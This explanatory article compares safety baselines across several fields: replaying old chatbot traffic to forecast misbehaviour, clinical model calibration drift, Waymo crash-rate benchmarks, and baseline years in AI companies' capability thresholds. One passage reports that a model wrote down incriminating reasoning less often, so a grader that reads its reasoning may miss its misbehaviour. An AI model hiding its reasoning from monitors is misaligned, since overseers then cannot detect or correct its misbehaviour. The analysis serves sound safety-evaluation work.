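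The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including the forecast for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. With a perfect simulation, using old traffic would still have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5, enough to reverse a forecast. When the team replayed GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.1's conversations, the rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7. A later comparison in the paper lists a simulated rate of 100.3 for GPT-5.2, apparently on its own conversations. If so, the new conversations probably explain most of the forecast error, unless changes to the simulation between the two runs contributed.

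Williams and colleagues took the old conversations from a long window to get broader coverage and protect against seasonal effects. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from 11 December to 31 January, while the GPT-5.4 outcomes come from two weeks in March. The team later concluded that more recent conversations might have worked better. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of that variation, so the pattern isn't firm evidence for a short window.

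In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from April 2023 to May 2024. In the main study, WildChat forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking in the replayed WildChat conversations at a similar rate to real use, although the models that wrote the original replies predated the problem.

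WildChat worked worst for the kinds of use that had changed most. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks). About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work that people now give to AI. Still, outside researchers can use WildChat to compare models from different companies, which they can't do with private traffic.

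Replay also can't find failures that are too rare for the sample. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it.

In September 2026, OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour. But the grader checked the models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. The grader may therefore have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, which could explain some of the drop.

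### Harm rates from one model to the next

To check the forecasts, Williams and colleagues also had to publish how often harmful replies occurred in real use. These rates, again per 100,000 replies, are a rare record of a developer's harm rates over time, and the same grader was used throughout.

| | GPT-5 (Aug–Nov 2025) | GPT-5.1 (Nov–Dec 2025) | GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025–Jan 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
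|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 gave hateful replies at 2.2 times the rate of GPT-5.2, about the same rate as GPT-5.1, and 3.4 times the rate of GPT-5. A system card would therefore show the rate more than doubling if it compared GPT-5.4 only with the previous model, GPT-5.2, but almost no change if it used GPT-5.1 instead.

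Raw rates like these reflect changes in both traffic and model behaviour. In the replay on GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate of hateful replies rose from 14.3 to 25.1, a factor of about 1.8. This suggests that most of the real increase came from the new model and the rest from new conversations or errors in the simulation.

Some trends are also too uncertain to interpret. GPT-5's self-harm rate is based on about 11 cases and GPT-5.4's on about 26, so the apparent fall of a third in the rate could be chance. The sample excludes business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

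### Clinical models and years of outcomes

Hospitals have a longer record of what happens when a reference becomes outdated. Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk of death or complications, and these estimates can later be checked against outcomes. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the outcome. Calibration drift occurs when predicted and actual risks move apart.

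Researchers built the EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of dying after heart surgery, using data from patients who had surgery in 1995. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found in *Dynamic Trends in Cardiac Surgery* that by 2010–11 it predicted more than twice as many deaths as occurred in England and Wales. A surgeon whose patients died at twice the average rate would still have had fewer deaths than the model predicted.

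A model can lose calibration while still ranking patients well, so a monitor that tracks only ranking can miss the drift. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict acute kidney injury from one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on the following nine years. In *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury*, they report that all seven still separated high-risk from low-risk patients but increasingly overestimated the risk. The error grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the more flexible random forest and neural network.

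Recalibration can correct this without rebuilding the model:

log(new odds) = a + b × log(old odds)

The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk. Setting b to 1 and a to −0.69 halves everyone's odds, so a risk of 10% becomes 5.3% and a risk of 40% becomes 25%. Patients stay in the same order of risk. Because the formula has only two unknowns, a hospital can estimate them from a short recent period and still rely on older records for how age, blood tests and other factors affect risk. A full refit estimates all those effects again, so it needs much more data from the recent period.

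Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) compared three policies in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*: leaving models unchanged, refitting them completely every year, and updating them only when a statistical test indicated that an update would help. The third policy gave the best-calibrated predictions. It mostly led to occasional recalibration, with timing that differed between types of model. Annual refits probably did worse because they added noise in years when little had changed.

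Another approach lets the data determine both when to update a model and which patients to use. In *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (2020), the same group monitored calibration continuously, using windows that shrink when predictions become less accurate. After an alarm, the system proposes a window of recent patients for the update. In simulations, these windows consisted mostly of patients from after the drift began.

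Updating a model is also harder when doctors act on its predictions. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of kidney injury for a group of patients, and doctors respond by changing their drugs, which prevents half the cases. The observed rate is then 10%, and the model appears to overestimate the risk. If the hospital recalibrates it, the model will predict a 10% risk for similar patients, and doctors may no longer intervene. The hospital would need to know which patients' drugs the doctors changed, because it can't tell from the outcomes alone whether the model was wrong or the doctors prevented the injuries. A participant in the NIST workshops asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects the monitoring of drift.

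## Driverless-car crash rates against human benchmarks

Whether a driverless car has crashed is easier to establish than whether a chatbot's answer was harmful, and US regulators have required operators to report crashes since 2021. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses its reports for a regularly updated comparison with human drivers. The metric is a ratio of two rates:

R = (fleet's crashes / fleet's miles) / (human drivers' crashes / human drivers' miles)

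An R of 0.2 means the fleet had 80% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo's current release covers 271.3 million miles driven without a person behind the wheel up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's rate | Crashes expected from humans | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
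|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The human rate comes from billions of miles, so the intervals treat it as exact. They cover only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes, not mistakes in choosing the human rate.

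The injury result has changed little since the early studies. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, but only 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). They later found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million miles, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

### Setting the human rate

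John Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, built the human benchmark in 2024. The benchmark divides police-reported crashes by government estimates of miles driven (Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, *Dynamic Benchmarks*, 2024). It covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways, in counties where Waymo operates.

The choice of counties greatly affects Waymo's measured reduction in crashes. In the current release, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 to 0.86 across the five areas. It is therefore 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, although Waymo has fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix.

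Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must also count the same events. Until June 2025, Waymo had to report any contact that caused damage, while records of human drivers' crashes usually begin with a police report. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that an early comparison of 42 automated-car crashes in California with national data concluded that the cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers. Different reporting rules probably explain part of that result. Waymo (2023) argued for comparing only crashes that human drivers would typically report. Waymo had two such crashes in its first million driverless miles.

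The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. Without this correction, the human rate would be 2.56 and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The NHTSA estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. But the airbag comparison also shows an 82% reduction without such a correction, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the correction.

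The human benchmark also depends on whether it counts crashes or the vehicles in them. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's record includes every crash that involves one of its cars, so the right reference is the rate of crashed vehicles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the human baseline as about 2.1 crashes per million miles. Dividing a fleet's crash rate by that baseline would give a ratio more than 50% too high.

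The human data are also ageing. Waymo's download files were labelled "2022benchmark" until at least September 2025, and on its current page Waymo still describes the human data as coming from Scanlon's 2024 study. Yet in a June blog post, Waymo (2026) described its results as a comparison with human drivers "over the same period".

Human driving has become safer since 2022, when there were 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles. Smart Cities Dive reports 36,640 deaths for 2025, which is roughly 1.15 per 100 million miles, or 15% lower, if people still drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If the human injury-crash rate in Waymo's cities fell by the same proportion, an up-to-date reference would lower Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers from 82% to 79%.

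Waymo also removed the comparison of police-reported crashes from its main page because, according to Waymo (2025), California's records of minor crashes are incomplete. It stopped comparing property-damage crashes after NHTSA relaxed its reporting rules. Both reasons are sound, and the police-reported results remained available to download. But readers of the main page no longer see the measure on which Waymo's early lead was smaller.

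### A reference that follows the fleet

Using a county's average human crash rate as the benchmark assumes that the fleet drives where everyone else drives. Taxis spend more time in busy districts, where people crash more often, so Chen and colleagues divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weight each cell's human crash rate by the share of the fleet's miles driven there. The result, which they call a dynamic benchmark, is a form of direct standardisation with the fleet's own mileage as the standard population.

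Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in quiet areas and 8 downtown, and drive 80% of their miles in quiet areas. Their average is 3.2. A driverless fleet that splits its miles equally between the two should be compared with a human rate of 5.0.

The table shows how much this adjustment multiplied the human rate, using 2022 crashes and 21.9 million Waymo miles, with 90% intervals in brackets.

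| Area | Police-reported | Any injury | Serious injury or death | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 1.38 (1.35–1.41) | 1.38 (1.34–1.42) | 1.47 (1.32–1.65) | 1.10 (0.88–1.34) |
| Phoenix | 1.14 (1.13–1.16) | 1.19 (1.16–1.22) | 1.20 (1.11–1.28) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |
| Los Angeles | 1.21 (1.18–1.24) | 1.34 (1.30–1.37) | 0.99 (0.91–1.07) | 0.93 (0.72–1.15) |

The right reference changed as Waymo expanded. Its first 100,000 miles in San Francisco were mainly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with fewer crashes than the rest of the city, and the multiplier was below 1. It rose above 1 as the service spread to the busier north-east. Comparison with the county average would therefore have made Waymo look safer than it was at first and less safe than it was later. In Arizona, the multiplier for police-reported crashes was 1.01 for an early fleet that served only the suburb of Chandler and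 1.14 for the later fleet, which also drove in central Phoenix.

Waymo adopted the method in October 2024, which raised its human benchmarks by 18–29%. Without a 29% increase, the current injury reduction would be 77% instead of 82%. The adjustment matters more for a fleet whose crash rate is close to that of human drivers. A crash rate 10% above the county average would be 15% below the benchmark after a 29% increase, so the choice of benchmark would determine whether the fleet appeared safer than human drivers.

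The human benchmark changes as Waymo's mix of cities changes, even when the method stays the same. Phoenix accounted for 37% of Waymo's miles up to March 2026, according to Waymo's earlier release, but only 23% of the miles added by June. At the current human crash rates for each city, the benchmark is 3.73 injury crashes per million miles for the earlier driving and 3.98 for the new driving.

Human crash rates also vary with time of day. In San Francisco, Waymo did 40.5% of its driving between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for all traffic. Adjusting for this difference alone raised the human rate by 5–16%, except for fatal crashes. However, the traffic data were from 2016 and covered only that city.

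In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used newer traffic data from four counties to adjust human crash rates for both place and time. This raised the 2023 human rates by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71, depending on crash type. Over 127 million miles, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than this benchmark, with a 95% interval of 77–88%. Without either adjustment, the reduction would have been between 69% and 75%. Waymo's public page adjusts only for place, so the human rate it uses is probably too low for the hours Waymo's cars drive.

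### What a running total can hide

Waymo's headline figures combine every driverless mile and every version of its software. The 50.7 million miles added between April and June 2026 make up less than a fifth of the total. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in those three months, the headline reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

Waymo says that splitting the data into shorter periods reduces statistical power. This is a good reason not to publish quarterly results for serious injuries, because the whole record contains only three such crashes. The argument is weaker for injury crashes in general, since at the usual rate Waymo would have about 34 in a quarter, compared with about 202 for human drivers. The 95% interval for the reduction would be 76–88%, narrow enough to detect a doubling of Waymo's injury-crash rate.

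Late data would also make a quarterly figure for serious injuries less reliable. Waymo needs a police report to classify these crashes, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by publication. The latest months may therefore look safer than they were until the missing reports come in.

### Common crashes and fatal ones

Some types of crash are common enough for a firm comparison. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15, a reduction of 96% with an interval of 94–98%. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes against an expected 169, a reduction of 48% (36–58%). Front-to-rear crashes account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Waymo had 8 injury crashes with motorcycles against an expected 43, and the interval for the reduction is wider, at 63–92%.

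Fatal crashes are much rarer. To show at the 5% level that a fleet's death rate is below the human rate, it needs this many miles:

m = u / λ

Here λ is the human death rate per mile, and u is the expected number of deaths at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few as the fleet has had. The value of u is 3.0 if the fleet has had no deaths, 4.7 after one and 6.3 after two. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the human rate, the fleet must drive u/λ miles. At the 2022 human rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, that is 224 million miles with no deaths, 354 million with one or 470 million with two.

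Waymo has driven 271 million miles, and at least one death has followed a crash with one of its cars. In September 2025, a motorcyclist rear-ended a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another driver, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, an article on Tucson.com. The motorcyclist's death counts regardless of who was at fault, because the human rate also counts deaths that way. Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

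The mileage required also depends on how safe the fleet really is. If its true death rate were a fifth of the human rate, 470 million miles would very probably be enough to show that it is safer. Waymo would reach that total in about a year at its current pace. If the true rate were half the human rate, the fleet would need about 1.4 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it, which would take more than five years.

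These distances are approximate because the national death rate includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo's comparison doesn't apply, and counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. Using the lower 2025 rate would increase every distance by about 17%.

### Criticisms and replies

Waymo employees wrote most of the main studies. *Dynamic Benchmarks* has five authors, all Waymo employees. Waymo says that journals have peer-reviewed its methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations, but those calculations still rely on mileage supplied by the company. Waymo credits feedback from two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, with prompting some of the changes it made to the method in October 2024.

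*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, so it doesn't need mileage data. Its results are consistent with the large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but the mix can't show whether a fleet crashes less overall.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure (Clubic, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection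 isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion (Infobae, *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes*, 2026).

Critics cited in the same article object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points out that this braking prevents about half of rear-end striking crashes, which are only a quarter of all crashes. Braking alone could so prevent only about an eighth of crashes, and Waymo's largest reductions are in other types of crashes.

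Insurance claims test the effect of older cars more directly. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with human drivers in general and with drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims and 88% fewer property-damage claims than drivers in general, and 90% and 86% fewer than drivers of the newer cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). These results largely resolve the objection about old cars, although cars from 2021 are no longer new.

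The objection about distracted drivers is harder to test. In its simulations, Waymo uses a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so Waymo can't calculate their crash rate. Waymo also argues that the average driver is the right reference for measuring how its cars change road safety today.

That is a fair answer for a city deciding whether to allow the service, but less so for a careful driver deciding whether to ride in one. If distracted or impaired driving made up 10% of miles and half of injury crashes, the remaining drivers would have injury crashes at 56% of the average rate, and Waymo's rate would be 68% lower than theirs. To match Waymo, they would have to crash at less than a fifth of the average rate.

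Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. Streetsblog NYC's *Crash Data* page includes the complaint that human driving is far too low a standard. Waymo says that its comparison with human drivers doesn't establish what level of safety is acceptable, and that it decides this separately before releasing new software.

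### A less closely matched comparison

Tesla's safety reports have used a much simpler reference, comparing the average distance between crashes for cars using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, with a US average for all vehicles. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) examined the company's revised figures. Drivers have used Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are less common per mile than on city streets, and they supervise it themselves. Teslas are also newer than the average American car.

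Road type alone can make a driving system look safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on freeways and three on city streets, and drive the same number of miles on each, so their average is two. A system that people use only on freeways, with one crash per million miles, would seem to halve the crash rate even though it is no safer than human drivers on the same roads.

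A poor match can also make a fleet look worse. The table compares a hypothetical city fleet's rate of 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles to four human rates from Waymo's publications.

| Human reference | Human rate per million miles | The fleet's result |
|---|---|---|
| Same counties, weighted by where the fleet drives | 5.77 | 64% lower |
| Same counties, unweighted | 4.72 | 56% lower |
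| National, crashed vehicles | 3.3 | 36% lower |
| National, crashes | 1.9 | 11% higher |

The last row is an error because it compares vehicles with crashes. The other three rows use the right unit, but using the national rate understates the advantage by almost half compared with the closest match. National averages can understate or overstate the advantage, depending on whether the system drives on harder or easier roads than the public.

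## Safety thresholds that name a baseline year

AI companies' safety policies contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Some thresholds are defined relative to the tools people had in a certain year, or to the pace of AI research that year. That year is a fixed reference, much like the 1961–1990 benchmark for climate, and choosing a different one can change whether a model has crossed the threshold.

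### The years in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (models speeding up AI research). A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The table lists the four thresholds that depend on a comparison with earlier or existing conditions.

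| Threshold | What the model must do | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| Cyberattacks, High | Remove existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations | No year given |
| Self-improvement, High | Help as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Those researchers' 2024 baseline |
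| Self-improvement, Critical | Speed up a new generation of models fivefold for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |

OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example baseline when it explains which dangers it tracks. A severe harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools available then. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so the 2021 baseline includes search engines and manuals but no popular chatbot.

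The cyberattack threshold doesn't name a baseline year, so its baseline can change even if the text stays the same. A tool that removed a bottleneck in 2025 will count as an existing tool in 2027, leaving fewer bottlenecks for the next model to remove.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document for regulators in California and the European Union, uses both kinds of reference. A model is in the lowest of three tiers for weapons if it offers minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, and in the middle tier if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If public information has improved enough since 2021, the same model could fit both descriptions.

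In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to revise the older framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way and that most of the existing text dated from 2023. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new safety reviews, but the company had apparently not published a new version of the framework by late that month. The 2021 and 2024 baselines therefore still seem to be in force.

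### Recreating the conditions of 2021

To test a model against the 2021 baseline, researchers could randomly divide novices into two groups, give both the tools available in 2021, and also give one group the model. The difference in success between the groups would be the model's effect.

Recreating 2021 conditions gets harder every year. Search engines now show AI-written answers, and many web pages are newer than 2021. Researchers can use archived pages and block AI tools, but participants still remember what they have learned from chatbots, which would make the model's effect look too small. People who depend on AI may also do worse without it than people did in 2021, which would make the effect look too large. Others may refuse to take part, as some software developers did in METR's follow-up study.

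Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a later baseline in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist whom the team would have to recruit in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Researchers could recreate this baseline with the 2023 models, if developers still offer them. But it treats whatever help those models gave as normal, while a 2021 baseline would count that help towards the threshold.

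OpenAI's 2024 baseline for its own researchers is also hard to apply to its current staff. Researchers who joined in 2026 have no 2024 record at the company, and those who were there in 2024 have gained two years of experience, so any estimate of what the staff would achieve without today's models is partly guesswork.

### A new generation in a fifth of the time

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is an improvement as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks, which implies a baseline of about 20 weeks.

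The length of a model generation depends on which dates mark its beginning and end. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version in December. It announced o3 later that month and released it in April 2025. The interval is 15 days from o1's full release to o3's announcement, but 31 weeks from o1's preview to o3's release, so a fifth of it could be from three days to six weeks. OpenAI's figure of 20 weeks is close to the 19 weeks between the two full releases, but the framework doesn't define the interval.

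An online post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, criticises the lack of a definition and argues that the speed test reacts too late. It estimates that about three years' worth of progress (seven months at five times the 2024 pace) could build up before the test triggers. The post also objects that OpenAI certifies the result itself. It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months.

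That limit would need no baseline year but would be hard to measure, because two working months are about 330 hours and no task in METR's January 2026 suite takes people more than 30 hours.

### How Anthropic redefined doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold requires the rate of progress to double, but the company has changed how it defines progress. In March 2025, version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* used effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

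Doubling the rate of progress therefore means squaring the yearly growth factor. In the current policy's example, 9-fold growth would have to become 81-fold. If growth only doubled to 18-fold, progress would be just 32% faster on this scale. The result also depends on the estimate of past growth. Growth of 81-fold is twice the baseline rate of progress if past growth was 9-fold, but only 1.24 times that rate if it was 35-fold.

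Version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one. Anthropic (2026) later explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either the pace of AI capabilities progress or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1, from April, made clear that capabilities had to progress twice as fast. This is usually harder to achieve than doubling productivity, because research also depends on computing power. If the pace of progress were proportional to the square root of researchers' productivity, doubling their productivity would speed up progress by only 41%.

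The current text, version 3.4, took effect in July and names no years for this threshold. Anthropic now compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Progress must be at least twice as fast as both:

required pace = 2 × the larger of (expected pace without AI, fastest past pace without AI)

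Automated research must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. Alternatively, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The table applies the formula to three invented situations, with progress in points per year.

| Situation | Expected pace without AI | Fastest past pace without AI | Required pace | Actual pace |
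|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research causes a surge | 8 | 8 | 16 | 17 |
| Extra computing power causes most of a surge | 12 | 8 | 24 | 17 |
| Automated research offsets a slowdown | 6 | 8 | 16 | 14 |

Only the surge from automated research reaches the required pace. When automated research offsets a slowdown, progress is 2.3 times as fast as it would be without AI, but it doesn't meet the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might just continue, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. The company admits this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

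Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any significantly redacted risk report about that model. The company's commitments to delay development in certain competitive situations apply only to models that have crossed the threshold.

### The same progress against two baselines

Anthropic no longer has to defend a choice of years, but it still has to decide when AI's contribution to research became significant. Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, shows how much that date can matter. Epoch reports that the leading score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier pace of about 8 points a year.

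| Baseline | Pace of the baseline | Recent pace relative to it | Pace needed to double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | about 8 points a year | 1.9 | about 16 points a year |
| After April 2024 | about 15 points a year | 1.0 | about 30 points a year |

If only the earlier period counts as free of significant AI help, progress would need to speed up by about another 5% to reach double the baseline. If the later period counts too, it would have to double again. At 16.4 points a year, growth in OpenAI's internal version of the index is just over double the earlier pace but only 9% above the later one. (Its scores may not be fully comparable with Epoch's.)

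These figures don't show that AI companies are close to Anthropic's threshold. Epoch's earlier period is not 2018–2024, so its ratio of 1.9 can't be used for the comparison in version 3.0. Progress may also have sped up for reasons other than AI doing research, such as companies using more computing power, hiring more people or finding better training methods. OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning had let it develop and release better models more often than ever.

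A different measure of progress gives different ratios. On METR's January 2026 suite, the growth rate of time horizons in the trend since 2024 is 2.2 times the rate in the trend since 2019, but only 1.5 times the rate in the trend since 2023. The two longer trends also include the years since 2024, so the ratios to growth before 2024 are probably higher.

Anthropic relied partly on judgement in its system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In February 2026, it concluded that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate entry-level AI research, which was a separate threshold at the time, but said that ruling out this capability was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

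Comparing an index's slope before and after a break is more objective, but someone has to choose the break. METR estimates that Anthropic's version of the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. That estimate depends on using October 2025 as the break, and its 95% interval includes 2, so the pace may or may not have doubled.

Moving the break can change the answer even when every score is exact. Suppose an index gains 7, 8, 14 and 16 points in four successive years.

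| Break after | Average yearly gain before | Average yearly gain after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 7.0 | 12.7 | 1.8 |
| Year 2 | 7.5 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| Year 3 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 1.7 |

Only a break after the second year shows a doubling. When the scores are noisy, an analyst who tries every break and reports the largest ratio will exaggerate the acceleration. Choosing the break in advance, for instance at the date researchers started using a new AI tool, avoids this.

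Anthropic's use of the fastest past pace has the opposite effect. Suppose true progress was 10 points a year in each of three past periods, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the three estimates will average 11.7 points, which raises the pace needed for a doubling from 20 points a year to 23.4. Anthropic measures each pace over at least three model generations, which makes the estimates less noisy and the bias smaller.

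### Risk compared with what rivals have released

Safety policies also use a moving reference, the models that other developers have already released. Comparing a new model with these shows how much risk it adds, which companies call its marginal risk.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards for a dangerous capability if it confirms that another developer has a model with that capability and weaker safeguards. It must also judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI could release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk. Safety experts disagreed about the new framework, although several praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

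Staying ahead of a rival is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose the rival's safeguards stop 80% of attackers and OpenAI's stop 99%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 81% and still be more protective than the rival. If attackers try both models and their chances of success with each are independent, the share who get through at least once would rise from 21% to 35%. The increase would be smaller if the attackers who beat the rival's safeguards were also the ones who could beat OpenAI's. The limit on overall risk would have to prevent this increase.

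Anthropic used to promise that it would keep its models' absolute risk acceptable whatever its rivals did. It dropped this promise because it thinks that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Now, if the industry's overall risk is high and Anthropic defends a decision partly by pointing to other models, it must disclose how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected the decision. If this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other models.

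Anthropic's comparison of itself with rivals can also commit it to stricter safeguards. If every competitor with a similarly capable model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their protections and to delay its models until it can. It also promises to delay if it is clearly in the lead and can't yet make such a case, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

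The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, uses individual models as references. Developers can do less testing if a new model is about as safe as, or safer than, a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have passed a full risk assessment, but a model released before the Code can also qualify if there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. METR (2025) includes this comparison between models in the risk acceptance section of a template for safety policies.

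The full assessment helps stop small increases from adding up. If each new model served as the reference for the next, and each were 5% riskier than the one before, the risk would double after 15 releases.

### What a fixed year and a moving reference each miss

Suppose 10% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with the tools of 2021, and each of four successive AI models raises their success rate.

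| Available help | Success rate | Relative to the previous model | Relative to 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
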